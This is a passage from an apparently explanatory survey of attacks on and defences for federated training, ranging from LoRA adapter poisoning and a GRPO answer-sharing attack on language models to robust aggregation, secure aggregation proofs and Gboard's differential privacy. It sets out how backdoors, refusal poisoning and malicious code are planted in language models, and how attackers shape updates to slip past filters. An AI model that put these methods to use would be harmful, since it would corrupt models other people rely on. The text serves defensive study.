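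Tao and colleagues' own defence did much better. Before federated training begins, the server trains a simple classifier on adapter updates from known harmless and harmful data. During federated training, it gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble the harmful ones. In the most effective version, each participant also trains a second adapter, used only for this check. That adapter doesn't change with the shared model, so its updates stay similar to those used to train the classifier. This version restored the share of safe answers to 77% with three attackers and 75% with five. It added 3% to the training time but doubled the memory needed.

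But the participants train the second adapter themselves, so an attacker could train it on harmless examples and the real one on harmful examples. Another version avoids this weakness by judging only the real adapter, but it is less reliable. In one test on Qwen2.5, 57% of answers were safe with this version, compared with 97% with the two-adapter version. The classifier had also learned from the same collections of harmful examples that the attackers used, which makes its task easier than recognising an unfamiliar attack. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that each base model needs a new classifier and that all participants must start with the same random values in their adapters.

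Researchers don't agree on which parameters a server should inspect. Tao and colleagues use matrix B, but *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) found that B is prone to false alarms and that A is a steadier signal. *FedLNS* (2026) examines the parameters that regulate the scale of values between layers and compares participants with one another over time, so the server doesn't need examples of an attack in advance.

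All these detectors look for suspicious participants, but every participant may be honest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a recent finding by Zhao and colleagues that poisoned examples can plant a backdoor even when they are spread among honest participants. Less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defences missed it. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses a related problem by filtering harmful examples on each participant's device. This helps participants who don't know that their data are harmful, but a malicious participant can skip the filter. In October 2026, *FedGraph*, which proposes another defence, still called the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

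An attacker may also want the model to refuse too many requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained a shared model to refuse requests connected with a chosen group, such as lawyers or supporters of a political party. When 10% of participants were malicious, the model refused fewer than 10% of these requests. Honest participants' examples probably counteract the attack by teaching the model to answer.

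### Sharing only the final layer

Participants can share even less of the network by training only its final layer, or head. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested this in October 2026 with a network that recognises simple sketches, such as circles, stars and donuts. The network isn't a language model, but the test shows what freezing the rest of a network prevents. The frozen part turns each sketch into 1,280 numbers, and the head turns these into a score for each of ten classes. Ten participants shared only the head's 12,810 parameters, 1.3% of the network's parameters.

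The leakage tests assumed a curious server. The server could use a single participant's update, computed in one step from five sketches, to work out which classes were present. Only sketches of a class can make the gradient for that class's bias negative, so a negative value shows that the class is present. Picking the classes with the five lowest values identified four of the five correctly. A more elaborate rule identified all five, but only when one of its settings was within a narrow range. The reconstructed sketches showed typical circles or stars, not the participant's own drawings. They were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than a blank picture.

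Averaging removed most of this leakage. With five or ten participants, the attack got 75% of the class counts right, whereas assuming equal numbers of each class would have got 80% right. This version of the attack needs only two successive broadcasts, the total number of sketches and the learning rate, so a participant could also try it, but it would be no more accurate.

Perifanis and Pavlidis then tested two kinds of poisoning. For the backdoor, malicious participants added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training sketches and labelled these "donut". In a separate attack, they labelled all their circles as donuts. These are the results after 50 rounds of plain averaging:

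| Malicious participants | Sketches with the pattern classified as donuts | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor | Share of all circles mislabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42% | 97.64% | 0% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.73% | 97.64% | 2.2% | 0.60% |
| 30% | 21.87% | 97.34% | 64.3% | 12.60% |
| 50% | 31.27% | 97.10% | 21.4% | 0.60% |

The circle attack worked with three attackers but not with five, because the three happened to hold most of the circles. For this kind of poisoning, an attacker's share of the relevant data matters more than the number of participants it controls.

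The backdoor was weak because the attackers couldn't change the frozen part of the network. Suppose the frozen part turns a sketch into the numbers h, and the same sketch with the pattern into h + d. The head computes the donut score as w·h plus a constant, so the pattern raises that score by w·d. If the pattern doesn't change the frozen part's output, d is zero, and no w can make the head respond to it. If d resembles the ordinary differences between sketches, a w that gives the pattern a large effect will also make the head misclassify sketches without it. Even when all ten participants were malicious, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time, though its success rate was still rising when training ended.

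Low-rank adapters offer less protection of this kind because they sit inside the network and can change the numbers that reach the final layer. A large language model also already distinguishes most words and phrases, so an attacker can easily find a trigger that it distinguishes from other text. Sharing only a head therefore limits an attacker most when the frozen network is small and the trigger is unusual.

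In this test, the server had kept 1,000 sketches from the original training. It used them to compute its own update, then gave more weight to participants whose updates agreed more closely with that update. It also rescaled all updates to the length of its own. This reduced the backdoor's success to 1.8% when 30% of participants were malicious and to 4.0% when 50% were.

### Influence through shared answers

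Participants can influence one another's models without exchanging parameters. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the words in the rewarded answers more likely. In the decentralised version, several participants write answers, send them to one another as plain text, and train their own models on all of them. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that a participant can use these answers to teach the other models unwanted behaviour.

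The attack exploits the way a common training method, GRPO, assigns credit. It compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73. Training applies this advantage to every word in the answer. If the attacker wrote the answer and began it with "All hail to the thief", the other models learn that phrase along with the solution.

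Blagoev and colleagues used four participants, one of them malicious, with small Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion parameters. They tried four attacks and measured the honest participants' models over 100 training steps:

| What the attacker put in its answers | Effect on the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers contained it, after as few as 40 steps |
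| The claim that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% success |
| Code that loads the attacker's software library | Over 50% success |
| Unnecessarily long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length |

The false sums also reduced the models' accuracy on new questions that required those sums. The library could be the most dangerous of the four, because its owner can add harmful code after the other participants have deployed their models.

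The attacker's influence depends on whether all participants answer the same questions. If they do, the attacker's answers compete with honest ones, and the attack failed when the attacker supplied only a very small share of the answers. If each participant chooses its own questions, the attacker writes all the answers to some of them and so controls what its poisoned answers are compared with. In that case, reducing the attacker's share hardly weakened the attack. The larger models, with 3 billion parameters, generally took longer to poison because more of the honest answers were correct and the attacker's stood out less.

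Clipping updates or searching them for anomalies can't help, because there are no updates. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences that check the text instead. In the first, each participant runs the incoming answers through its own model and rejects any that contain a word outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the attacks that used the irrelevant phrase and the library. It didn't stop the false sums, since "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =", or the long answers, which the attacker had taken from the model itself. This defence also works only if all participants have the same model.

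In the second defence, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges each answer. It stopped the phrase and the library completely, but the false sums still spread for about 50 steps before the models unlearned them. Long answers got through again, and a length limit would be the obvious remedy. The judge was also strict with honest participants, accepting only about 75% of the correct, unaltered solutions in one test. The attackers didn't try to evade either defence, so an attacker who did might do better.

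The attacker has less freedom here than in federated averaging, because the other participants compute their own updates and the attacker can't scale up its contribution to replace their models. It also learns little about them, since all participants draw their questions from the same data and have no private records to reveal. But when participants train on each other's answers, each has some control over the others' models, even if they never share parameters.

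## Filtering out harmful updates when the server cannot see them

A server that receives each update separately can try to recognise the harmful ones. The filters tested on language models work this way, and some of them succeeded when honest participants had similar data but failed when the data differed. Secure aggregation rules out such filters because it hides individual updates to protect the participants' privacy. Researchers have tried to combine filtering with secure aggregation by using cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware. The proofs can establish that a hidden update has an acceptable size or direction, but an update can meet both conditions and still be harmful.

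### Three replacements for the average

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, list three of the standard rules:

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value of all the updates.
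- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops some of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. With n participants, of whom up to f may be malicious, it adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

Suppose five hospitals train a model with one parameter. Four honest hospitals send the updates 1, 4, 5 and 7, which average 4.25. The fifth is an attacker and sends 83, which raises the average to 20. The median of the five updates is 5. The trimmed mean drops the 1 and the 83 and gives 5.33. Krum, with f = 1, adds up the distances from each update to its two nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. The total is 3 for the update of 5, between 4 and 7 for the other honest updates, and 154 for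 the attacker's, so Krum picks 5. Sending 83,000 instead of 83 would not change the result under any of the three rules.

The attacker can still set the median to any value between 4 and 5 by sending that value. The more the honest updates differ, the further it can shift the median. Shome and Eiers describe an existing attack that takes advantage of such differences. It estimates the normal range of each parameter's updates and chooses harmful values inside that range, so that they shift the result without standing out.

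### An honest hospital that looks like an attacker

Now suppose nobody is attacking, and the 83 comes from a children's hospital whose patients need a very different model. The server receives the same five numbers as before. The median is still 5, and it would be 5 if the children's hospital had sent 8 or 8,000. The trimmed mean and Krum discard the hospital's update. This happens in every round, so the model never fits the children, although their hospital may have joined because the model worked badly for them.

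The server can't tell from the numbers whether it is in the first case, where a result near 5 is right, or the second, where it is wrong. Participants' data differ by design, because federated learning is meant to use data that no single party has. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore argue that the server should accept even models that have low accuracy and are far from the shared one.

They also measured how the median affects accuracy when nobody attacks. A word-prediction model trained with median-based aggregation reached 16.2%, compared with 19.3% under averaging. They accept that the median protects against model replacement, but it does so by ignoring much of what honest participants contribute. A keyboard provider would lose those contributions in every round, including the great majority without an attacker.

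### Why Krum chose the attacker's model

Krum can even make a backdoor easier to plant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum was very likely to pick the attacker's model when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of them.

When a model is nearly trained, honest updates point in many different directions. Suppose every honest update has a length of 1 and any two are at right angles, as unrelated directions roughly are when there are millions of parameters. Any two honest updates are then about 1.41 apart. An attacker's update with a length of 0.3, at right angles to all the others, is only about 1.04 from each of them. It is the nearest neighbour of every honest update because it lies close to the starting point, in the middle of the honest updates. Krum's measure of normality therefore favours an attacker who changes the model very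 little, and a backdoor may need only a small change.

The attacker also no longer has to scale up its update, because Krum doesn't average updates. The backdoored model becomes the next shared model unchanged. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, is similarly vulnerable according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, although the attacker must again scale up its update while keeping it close to the shared model.

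An attacker who knows the filter can prepare for it during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose this objective:

attacker's loss = α × (error on the shared task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks to the filter)

The second term can represent any measure the server uses, such as distance or direction, as long as the attacker can compute or estimate it. The attacker chooses α to balance the strength of the backdoor against the risk of detection.

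### How well the newest filters work

Filters have improved since then, though mostly under favourable conditions. In September 2026, Shome and Eiers proposed one that uses compression, which many systems already apply to updates to save bandwidth. The server compresses and decompresses each update again and measures five effects, such as how much the update changed and how small the compressed version was. It then takes a weighted median of the updates, giving less weight to those whose effects differ from the majority's.

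Shome and Eiers tested their filter on three datasets against six attacks, with 9 of 25 participants malicious. It gave the most accurate model in 7 of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the other 11. That is a strong result with more than a third of the participants attacking. But all participants had similar data, so the tests avoid the problem of the children's hospital. The attackers also tried only to lower the model's general accuracy, not to insert backdoors. Shome and Eiers assume that most participants are honest.

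*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed specifically against backdoors. The filter rescales the numbers in each update and then raises them to a power, which makes large changes stand out. If one number is three times another, for example, it is 27 times as large after both are cubed. An earlier filter used the same power in every round. Hu and colleagues point out that with a low power the server may miss a carefully hidden backdoor, while with a high one it may reject honest participants with unusual data. Their filter uses a high power when the updates point in similar directions and a lower one when they are spread out. It then compares all updates with the centre of a group of updates that most resemble each other.

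According to the paper, this reduces the success of backdoors and preserves accuracy better than existing defences. However, the filter is most lenient in groups whose members have very different data, because their updates are always spread out, and these are also the groups where a backdoor is easiest to hide. The method also requires most of the participants picked for each round to be honest.

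In a survey also from September 2026, Raj and colleagues suggest reading such results with caution. Most studies vary participants' data in only one way, usually by giving them uneven mixes of classes from a standard image collection, but a defence can perform very differently when the data is divided another way. Raj and colleagues call for tests that combine several kinds of difference between participants' data and let them change over time, as they would in a real system. They also recommend combining several defences, since each misses different attacks.

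### Masks that cancel in the sum

The server needs the individual updates to run any of these filters, but an honest-but-curious server could also use them to reconstruct training data. Secure aggregation prevents this. The standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, hides each update with random numbers called masks. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

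Suppose A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and −2. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 25.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 +17 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40 +25 | −10 |
| C | −2 | −17 −25 | −44 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server learns only that the updates sum to 6. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked update is equally likely to be any number below the limit and reveals nothing about the true update.

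Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears after the three have agreed on their masks, the messages from A and B sum to 50 instead of 8, because the masks they share with C don't cancel. Each participant therefore splits the secret used to generate its masks among the others in advance, so that enough of them can help the server remove the leftover masks. But C's message may only be late, and a server that had both the message and the masks could read C's update. To prevent this, every participant also adds a mask of its own. The others help the server remove either a participant's own mask or its shared masks, but never both.

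Secure aggregation does not always hide A's update from the server, which can work it out if B and C pass on their masks and updates. Participants still receive the result of each round, so secure aggregation also gives no protection against attacks in which one participant analyses successive broadcasts.

It also prevents the server from identifying an attacker. If C sends an update of 998 instead of −2, the sum is 1,006. The server can detect that something is wrong, but not whether A, B or C is responsible. With a subtler attack, the sum looks normal. If a participant discovers a backdoor months later, the server has no record of individual updates that could show who planted it.

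To use a median or Krum, the server would have to compare the hidden numbers with one another. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) explains that doing this under encryption would take general-purpose secure computation, which is impractical for models with many parameters and systems with many participants. Designs that divide each update between two servers can perform more complicated checks, but they protect privacy only if the servers don't collude. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) considers that assumption unrealistic when one company runs both servers, and using an outside operator adds work and risk.

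### Proving that a hidden update is short

A limit on each update's length is much easier to check, because the server doesn't have to compare participants. Normally, the server could shorten any update that exceeds the limit. When it can't see the updates, participants have to do this themselves, and a malicious one would not. Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, therefore requires each participant to prove that its update is within the limit.

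The participant first sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement about the update is true without revealing anything else. The server can combine the commitments in the same way as the masked updates, so a participant can't prove something about a short update and then submit a long one.

Ma and colleagues describe one way to construct such a proof. To show that a secret whole number x lies between −B and B, the participant finds four whole numbers that satisfy

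B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so the remainder B² − x² can always be written this way if x is within the limit. With B = 10 and x = 7, the remainder is 51, which is 7² + 1² + 1² + 0². With x = 12, the remainder is −44, and no squares add up to a negative number. The participant proves that it knows four suitable numbers without revealing them or x. It also has to prove that they are all fairly small, because the arithmetic wraps around here too and −44 would otherwise count as a large positive number. To limit the length of a whole update, the participant replaces x² with the sum of the squares of all the update's parameters.

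The proof is enough to stop the simplest form of model replacement. Lycklama and colleagues tested one attacker among 30 participants per round on handwritten digits, and one among 40 on CIFAR-10. A single submission planted the backdoor when its length was not limited, but failed under limits of 4 and 5, even when the attacker used one of three methods designed to work within a limit. Limits of 1 and 5 also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy, as long as the backdoor concerned common inputs such as ordinary sevens.

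Later systems have mainly reduced the cost and dealt with participants who refuse to cooperate. ACORN, which Bell and colleagues published in 2023, also adds zero-knowledge proofs to masking. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for comparing such protocols by simulation, notes that ACORN saves communication by having each participant share masks with only some of the others. Ma and colleagues compare the number of times the server has to contact the participants to compute one sum:

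| System | Exchanges per sum | If a participant cheats |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | The server has to abandon the sum |
| ACORN, detecting version | 7 | The server has to abandon the sum |
| ACORN, robust version | 9 to 13 with 1,000 participants | The server completes the sum without it |
| Armadillo | 3 | The server completes the sum without it |

The number of exchanges matters because the server has to wait for enough phones to answer each time. The last column matters because if one invalid message forces the server to start again, a single participant can hold up training for everyone without getting a harmful update accepted.

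Armadillo avoids this by having participants encrypt their updates so that the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the updates. A committee of participants helps the server compute the sum of the keys, which are much smaller than the updates. Computing a sum was up to 8.9 times faster than with the robust version of ACORN, though each participant did about 1.6 times as much computation. The settings Ma and colleagues tested allow for at most 5% malicious participants and 5% who drop out, so they suit large systems better than a group of five hospitals.

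The privacy guarantee also depends on the server following the protocol. Ma and colleagues show that a malicious server could trick an honest committee member into filing a complaint that reveals another participant's key. They also argue that, when participants have to prove facts about their updates, the privacy proofs for RoFL and the detecting version of ACORN don't hold against a malicious server.

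### What a limit on length leaves open

Armadillo guarantees that malicious participants can influence the result only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range, but that may be enough to create a backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both concluded that limits are of little use against backdoors for rare inputs.

The length an attacker needs also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this for their word-prediction model, scaling up each update 80-fold to survive the averaging. Making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. With the rarer word "palatable", the length rose to 89.5. But when the trigger ended in "tastes" instead of "is", "delicious" took only 26.7. An attacker who only wants to promote the restaurant can choose a wording whose update fits within the limit.

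A limit on each update also doesn't limit the combined influence of a person with several accounts. Someone with ten accounts can submit ten short updates in the same direction, each with a valid proof, which is much easier to arrange when the participants are phones than when they are hospitals. Researchers call this a Sybil attack, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) examines it as a way to plant backdoors in systems such as RoFL.

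The proofs also don't show what data an update was trained on. A participant who trains on mislabelled photographs produces an update of ordinary length and can truthfully prove that its length is ordinary. A participant who trains honestly and only wants to learn about the others' data can do the same.

### Checking a hidden model against a trusted one

Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, went further and had participants prove something about the direction of their hidden models. The server has a small dataset that it knows to be clean and trains a baseline model W₀ on it. Participant i's model W_i then receives the weight

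weight = max(0, ⟨W_i, W₀⟩ / ⟨W_i, W_i⟩)

where ⟨a, b⟩ means multiplying the matching parameters of a and b and adding up the products. The weight is zero if the two models point in clearly different directions. Participants prove that they have computed the weight correctly, and a form of encryption lets the server decrypt only the weighted sum.

Under this rule, a participant can't increase its influence by scaling up its model. Suppose the baseline is (4, 2) and a participant submits (2, 2). The weight is 12/8 = 1.5, so the participant contributes (3, 3). If it submits (20, 20) instead, the weight falls to 120/800 = 0.15, and the contribution is still (3, 3). In the experiments, the shared model stayed accurate when 20% of participants tried to ruin it, including some who multiplied their parameters. It also stayed accurate when 10% trained on swapped labels.

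Cai and colleagues didn't test backdoors with triggers, and the rule may be poorly suited to stopping them. It compares whole models rather than updates, so a backdoored model that differs only slightly from an honest one points in almost the same direction and gets almost the same weight.

The theoretical guarantee is weak as well. Cai and colleagues prove, for simple loss functions, that the shared model stays within a certain distance of the best possible model, however many participants are malicious. But in the long run that distance is twice the length (Euclidean norm) of the best model's parameter vector. The best model with the sign of every parameter reversed would therefore satisfy the guarantee, although it would probably be useless.

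The method is also slow. In one round on MNIST with a laptop processor, the server took 594 seconds to verify the encrypted models and 1,015 seconds to combine and decrypt them. With a few seconds for checking keys, the total was almost 27 minutes, compared with 99 seconds for local training. Verification time grows with the number of parameters. It was about 1.2 seconds per participant for 1,000 parameters, so at the same rate, verifying a LoRA adapter with 65,536 parameters for a single matrix would take about 77 seconds per participant, and a language model has many such matrices.

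The clean dataset may be an even greater obstacle. Hu and colleagues point out that servers in federated learning often can't obtain one because the data are private. A server that does have one evaluates every participant's model against it. If the dataset contains no children's scans, the baseline provides no grounds for trusting a model that has learned from them.

### Filtering inside trusted hardware

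Trusted hardware makes most of the cryptography unnecessary. Some processors contain an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's operator can't normally read. In the design Raj and colleagues describe, participants send encrypted updates to the server, which passes them to this area. A program decrypts and combines the updates only inside the area, and the server's operator receives the finished model. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program that is running, so participants can check the program before they send anything.

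The program works on unencrypted updates, so it can apply any filter at ordinary speed, including a median or one of the newer methods. But participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Raj and colleagues also mention limited memory, which is a problem for large models, and side channels. Side channels are indirect traces, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses, that may let an observer work out what is being processed.

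Even perfect hardware wouldn't make the filter better at distinguishing the children's hospital from an attacker. The choice of filter also affects privacy, because the result leaves the isolated area and goes to everyone. If the program uses Krum, the next shared model is one participant's model, and every recipient can subtract the previous broadcast to obtain that participant's complete update. A plain average would mix that update with all the others. Exposing individual updates in this way is also why some robust rules made training data easier to reconstruct.

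## Limiting each participant's influence with clipping and noise: Google's keyboard

A filter that rejects suspicious-looking updates may also reject those of an honest but unusual hospital. Participant-level differential privacy instead treats all participants alike: it caps the length of every update, and the server adds enough random noise to hide any one participant's contribution. Google trains the language models of its Gboard keyboard this way. The method protects each participant's data from the others and also limits how much each participant can change the model, but the noise harms the model too much unless the group is very large.

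### How far one participant can move the model

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, write the server's step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (1/m) × (sum of the clipped updates + noise)

Here m is the number of participants in the round, and S is the clipping limit. The noise is a separate random number for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation zS, where z is the noise multiplier.

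Each participant can add at most S to the sum, so it can move the average by at most S/m compared with sending nothing. An attacker can move the average by at most 2S/m compared with sending an honest update, because its update can point in the opposite direction.

These limits apply to the average in one round, not to the finished model. A participant that joins ten rounds can influence the average ten times. Many servers also use momentum, which carries part of each change into later rounds. With Google's momentum of 0.9, a single change eventually moves the model ten times as far as it did at first. The other participants then train from a different starting point, and the resulting changes in their updates may shrink or enlarge the difference in the model. Clipping alone doesn't prevent this difference from growing, because each of the other participants' updates can also change by up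 to 2S.

The noise also limits participant A's influence through these reactions. The others compute their updates only from their own data and the broadcasts, and every broadcast already contains noise. If the broadcasts barely depend on whether A took part, the others' updates can't depend much on it either. It is therefore enough to add up the privacy loss from A's own contributions over all the rounds it joins.

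### One guarantee in two directions

Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in whether one participant's data are included. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random noise, and E any set of possible results. Participant-level differential privacy requires that

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

and that the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

For privacy, let E be the set of results from which an attacker would conclude that a hospital treats patients with a certain disease. If the probability of this conclusion is p without the hospital's data, it is at most e^ε p + δ with them. This limit holds however the attacker analyses the broadcasts, even if the attacker has altered the model first. The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the model could learn just as well from the other hospitals.

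To apply the same inequality to influence, let E be the set of all models that contain a certain backdoor, and let the participant be the attacker. The inequality then limits how much the attacker's presence can raise the probability of the backdoor. Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved such limits for poisoned records in centralised training (*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, 2019), and Xie and colleagues extended them to participants in federated learning.

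The proof is short. Let C be the harm that a model does, measured by a number that is never negative, such as the share of triggers on which a backdoor works. Its expected value is

average of C = ∫₀^∞ P(C > a) da

If δ = 0, one attacker can raise each probability in the integral by at most a factor of e^ε, so the average rises by at most the same factor. Adding the attackers one at a time gives

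expected harm with k attackers ≤ e^(kε) × expected harm without them

If δ is greater than zero and the harm never exceeds C_max, the limit rises by δ × C_max × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the guarantee soon becomes very weak:

| Attackers | Factor | Limit if the harm is 0.1% without them | Limit if the harm is 10% without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 74% |
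| 5 | 148 | 15% | None |
| 7 | 1,097 | None | None |

The probability of the wrong answer without an attack matters as much as the number of attackers. If the honest participants have no examples of a rare input, their data hardly determine how the model classifies it, and a particular wrong answer may be fairly likely even without an attack. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare inputs on which backdoors last longest.

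The factors compare training with an attacker to training without one. Comparing a dishonest participant with the same participant acting honestly takes two steps, removing the honest data and then adding the dishonest data, so the factor for one attacker at ε = 1 is e², or about 7.4.

These limits describe the worst case, and known attacks may do much less damage than they allow. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two kinds of privately trained model and found that the attacks needed many poisoned records to succeed.

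Xie and colleagues also used the guarantee to certify individual predictions, which means proving that no attack by a given number of participants could change them. In one test, 200 participants trained a model to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. At the best setting, with an ε of about 0.63, the model was 97% accurate and some of its predictions were certified against up to about four attackers. Less noise weakened the guarantee, and more noise made its predictions too uncertain.

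However, each certified prediction was an average over 1,000 models, each trained with fresh noise. Every training run uses the participants' data again, so the total privacy budget would be about 630 instead of 0.63. The experiment supports the theory but isn't a practical way to run a system.

### The keyboard models of 2023

Google tried out federated learning for its keyboard in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained with such a guarantee. These small models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, suggest the next word or rank possible words as the user types.

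Each round combined the updates of at least 6,500 phones. For British English, the researchers set the clipping limit to 5, so one phone could move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise multiplier was 7, which means the standard deviation of the noise in any direction was seven times the largest change one phone could make.

Getting a strong guarantee from this much noise usually requires the server to pick participants at random. Google can't do that, because phones train only when they are charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Its algorithm, DP-FTRL, instead requires each phone to wait between contributions, and a timer on the phone enforces a wait of one to six days. DP-FTRL also correlates the noise between rounds, so later noise cancels part of the earlier noise and less builds up in the model.

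Google reports the strength of the guarantee as zCDP, a measure of differential privacy suited to normally distributed noise. Smaller values mean stronger protection. The published values range from 0.25 to 1.86, which correspond to an ε of 4.49 and 13.69 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows five of the next-word models, with the change in accuracy that Google measured on users' phones:

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone joined | zCDP | Change in accuracy | Compared with |
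|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | +12.49% | Word-sequence counts |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% | Word-sequence counts |
| English (India) | 7.7 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | +0.40% | Neural network without the guarantee |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% | Neural network without the guarantee |
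| English (US) | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | +0.15% | Neural network without the guarantee |

The private models were at least as accurate as the neural networks they replaced, though users in the US picked the suggested words slightly less often. The comparison doesn't show how much the noise alone hurt the models, because Google first trained the new models on public web pages, which may have made up for some of the loss. In one test, this pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds, and fewer rounds mean a stronger privacy guarantee for the same noise.

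The guarantee covers every model that Google sends to phones during training, not only the finished one, so it protects a phone's owner against other participants who compare successive models. Xu and colleagues note that a phone that breaks the rules can't weaken the privacy of phones that follow them.

The limit on influence is less secure because, in the published algorithm, each phone clips its own update and runs the timer. An attacker who controls the phone's software could skip both, and the limit would no longer apply to that phone. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a trusted server does the clipping. A server that receives individual updates can clip them, but under secure aggregation the participants would have to prove to the server that their updates are short.

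Even for a phone that follows the rules, the formula with e^ε is of little use here, because at ε = 4.49 it allows a single phone to multiply the expected harm by 89.

### From phones to sealed servers

Google first improved the guarantee by designing better noise. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one new way of correlating the noise reduced the zCDP of a production model from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. But that method used a lot of memory, and Google had to estimate the number of rounds and the phones' waiting times in advance. The paper introduces a method that is nearly as good, needs far less memory and is less affected by wrong estimates.

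Xu and Zhang (2025) announced in *Synthetic and federated* that, by July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on users' data had a differential-privacy guarantee. Google had also begun to pretrain the models on conversations invented by large language models. Before private training on users' data, this made next-word prediction 22.8% more accurate than pretraining on web text, but after private training the advantage was slight.

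A larger change followed in September 2026. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. All training then takes place inside trusted hardware on Google's servers, so phones no longer compute updates. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes Google's earlier use of such hardware to find new words for the keyboard.

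Before uploading its data, the phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process it. The system releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and outside experts can read the programs to check the clipping and noise. This system doesn't meet the original definition of federated learning, which requires the data to stay on the phone. In 2024, Google proposed a new definition based on participants' control over their data and over the programs that use it.

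The program has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread them evenly over the rounds. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, each phone's data was used in at most three rounds, compared with eight in the old system, and those rounds were at least 1,822 apart instead of 561. To reach a zCDP of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

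The new system also reached more people. Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days for a Japanese model. In the old system, 8.5 million phones contributed over 38 days, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point. In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new system cut the zCDP from 0.641 to 0.215 without noticeably affecting typing speed or how often users corrected words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

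This design prevents several methods used in earlier attacks. A malicious phone can still upload false data, but it can't scale up an update, skip the clipping or join extra rounds, because the program on the server controls all three. The phone also receives no broadcasts during training, so it can't compare successive models or adjust its attack to other participants' responses. These protections depend on trusted hardware, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge currently has security weaknesses.

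The improvement in zCDP also limits what an attacker can do. The definition of zCDP leads to a tighter bound than the one with e^ε. If an outcome has probability p without the attackers, then k phones can raise it to at most

exp(−(√ln(1/p) − k√ρ)²)

where ρ is the zCDP value. The formula applies as long as k√ρ is smaller than √ln(1/p), and beyond that there is no limit. For an outcome with a probability of 1% without the attackers, the limits are:

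| Phones the attacker controls | Old system (zCDP 0.641) | New system (zCDP 0.215) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 74% | 23% |
| 3 | None | 57% |
| 5 | None | None |

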